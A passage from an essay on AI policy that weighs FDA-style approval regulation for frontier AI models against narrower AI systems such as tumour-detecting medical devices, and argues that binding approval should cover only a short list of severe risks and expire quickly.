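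Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation, but it also calls for preparation, making seven recommendations for governments to pursue before they apply approval to frontier models. If both sides accept that the tests aren't ready, their main remaining disagreement is whether to build the agency while the tests improve or wait until they have.

The FDA already approves some AI systems. By May 2024 it had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a stated purpose, a known group of patients, and doctors who can check its answers. The FDA can also approve some planned updates along with the device. The housing-benefit program has similar features, so approval would suit it better than it would suit a general-purpose model, even though most proposals for an FDA-style agency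 target frontier models.

The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, but nobody could make that judgment for every use of a model. This is another reason to limit binding approval of frontier models to a short list of severe risks. Approval would also have to expire quickly. When the FDA approved aducanumab on a surrogate endpoint, it gave Biogen up to nine years to confirm that the drug helped patients, and few frontier models are likely to stay in use that long.
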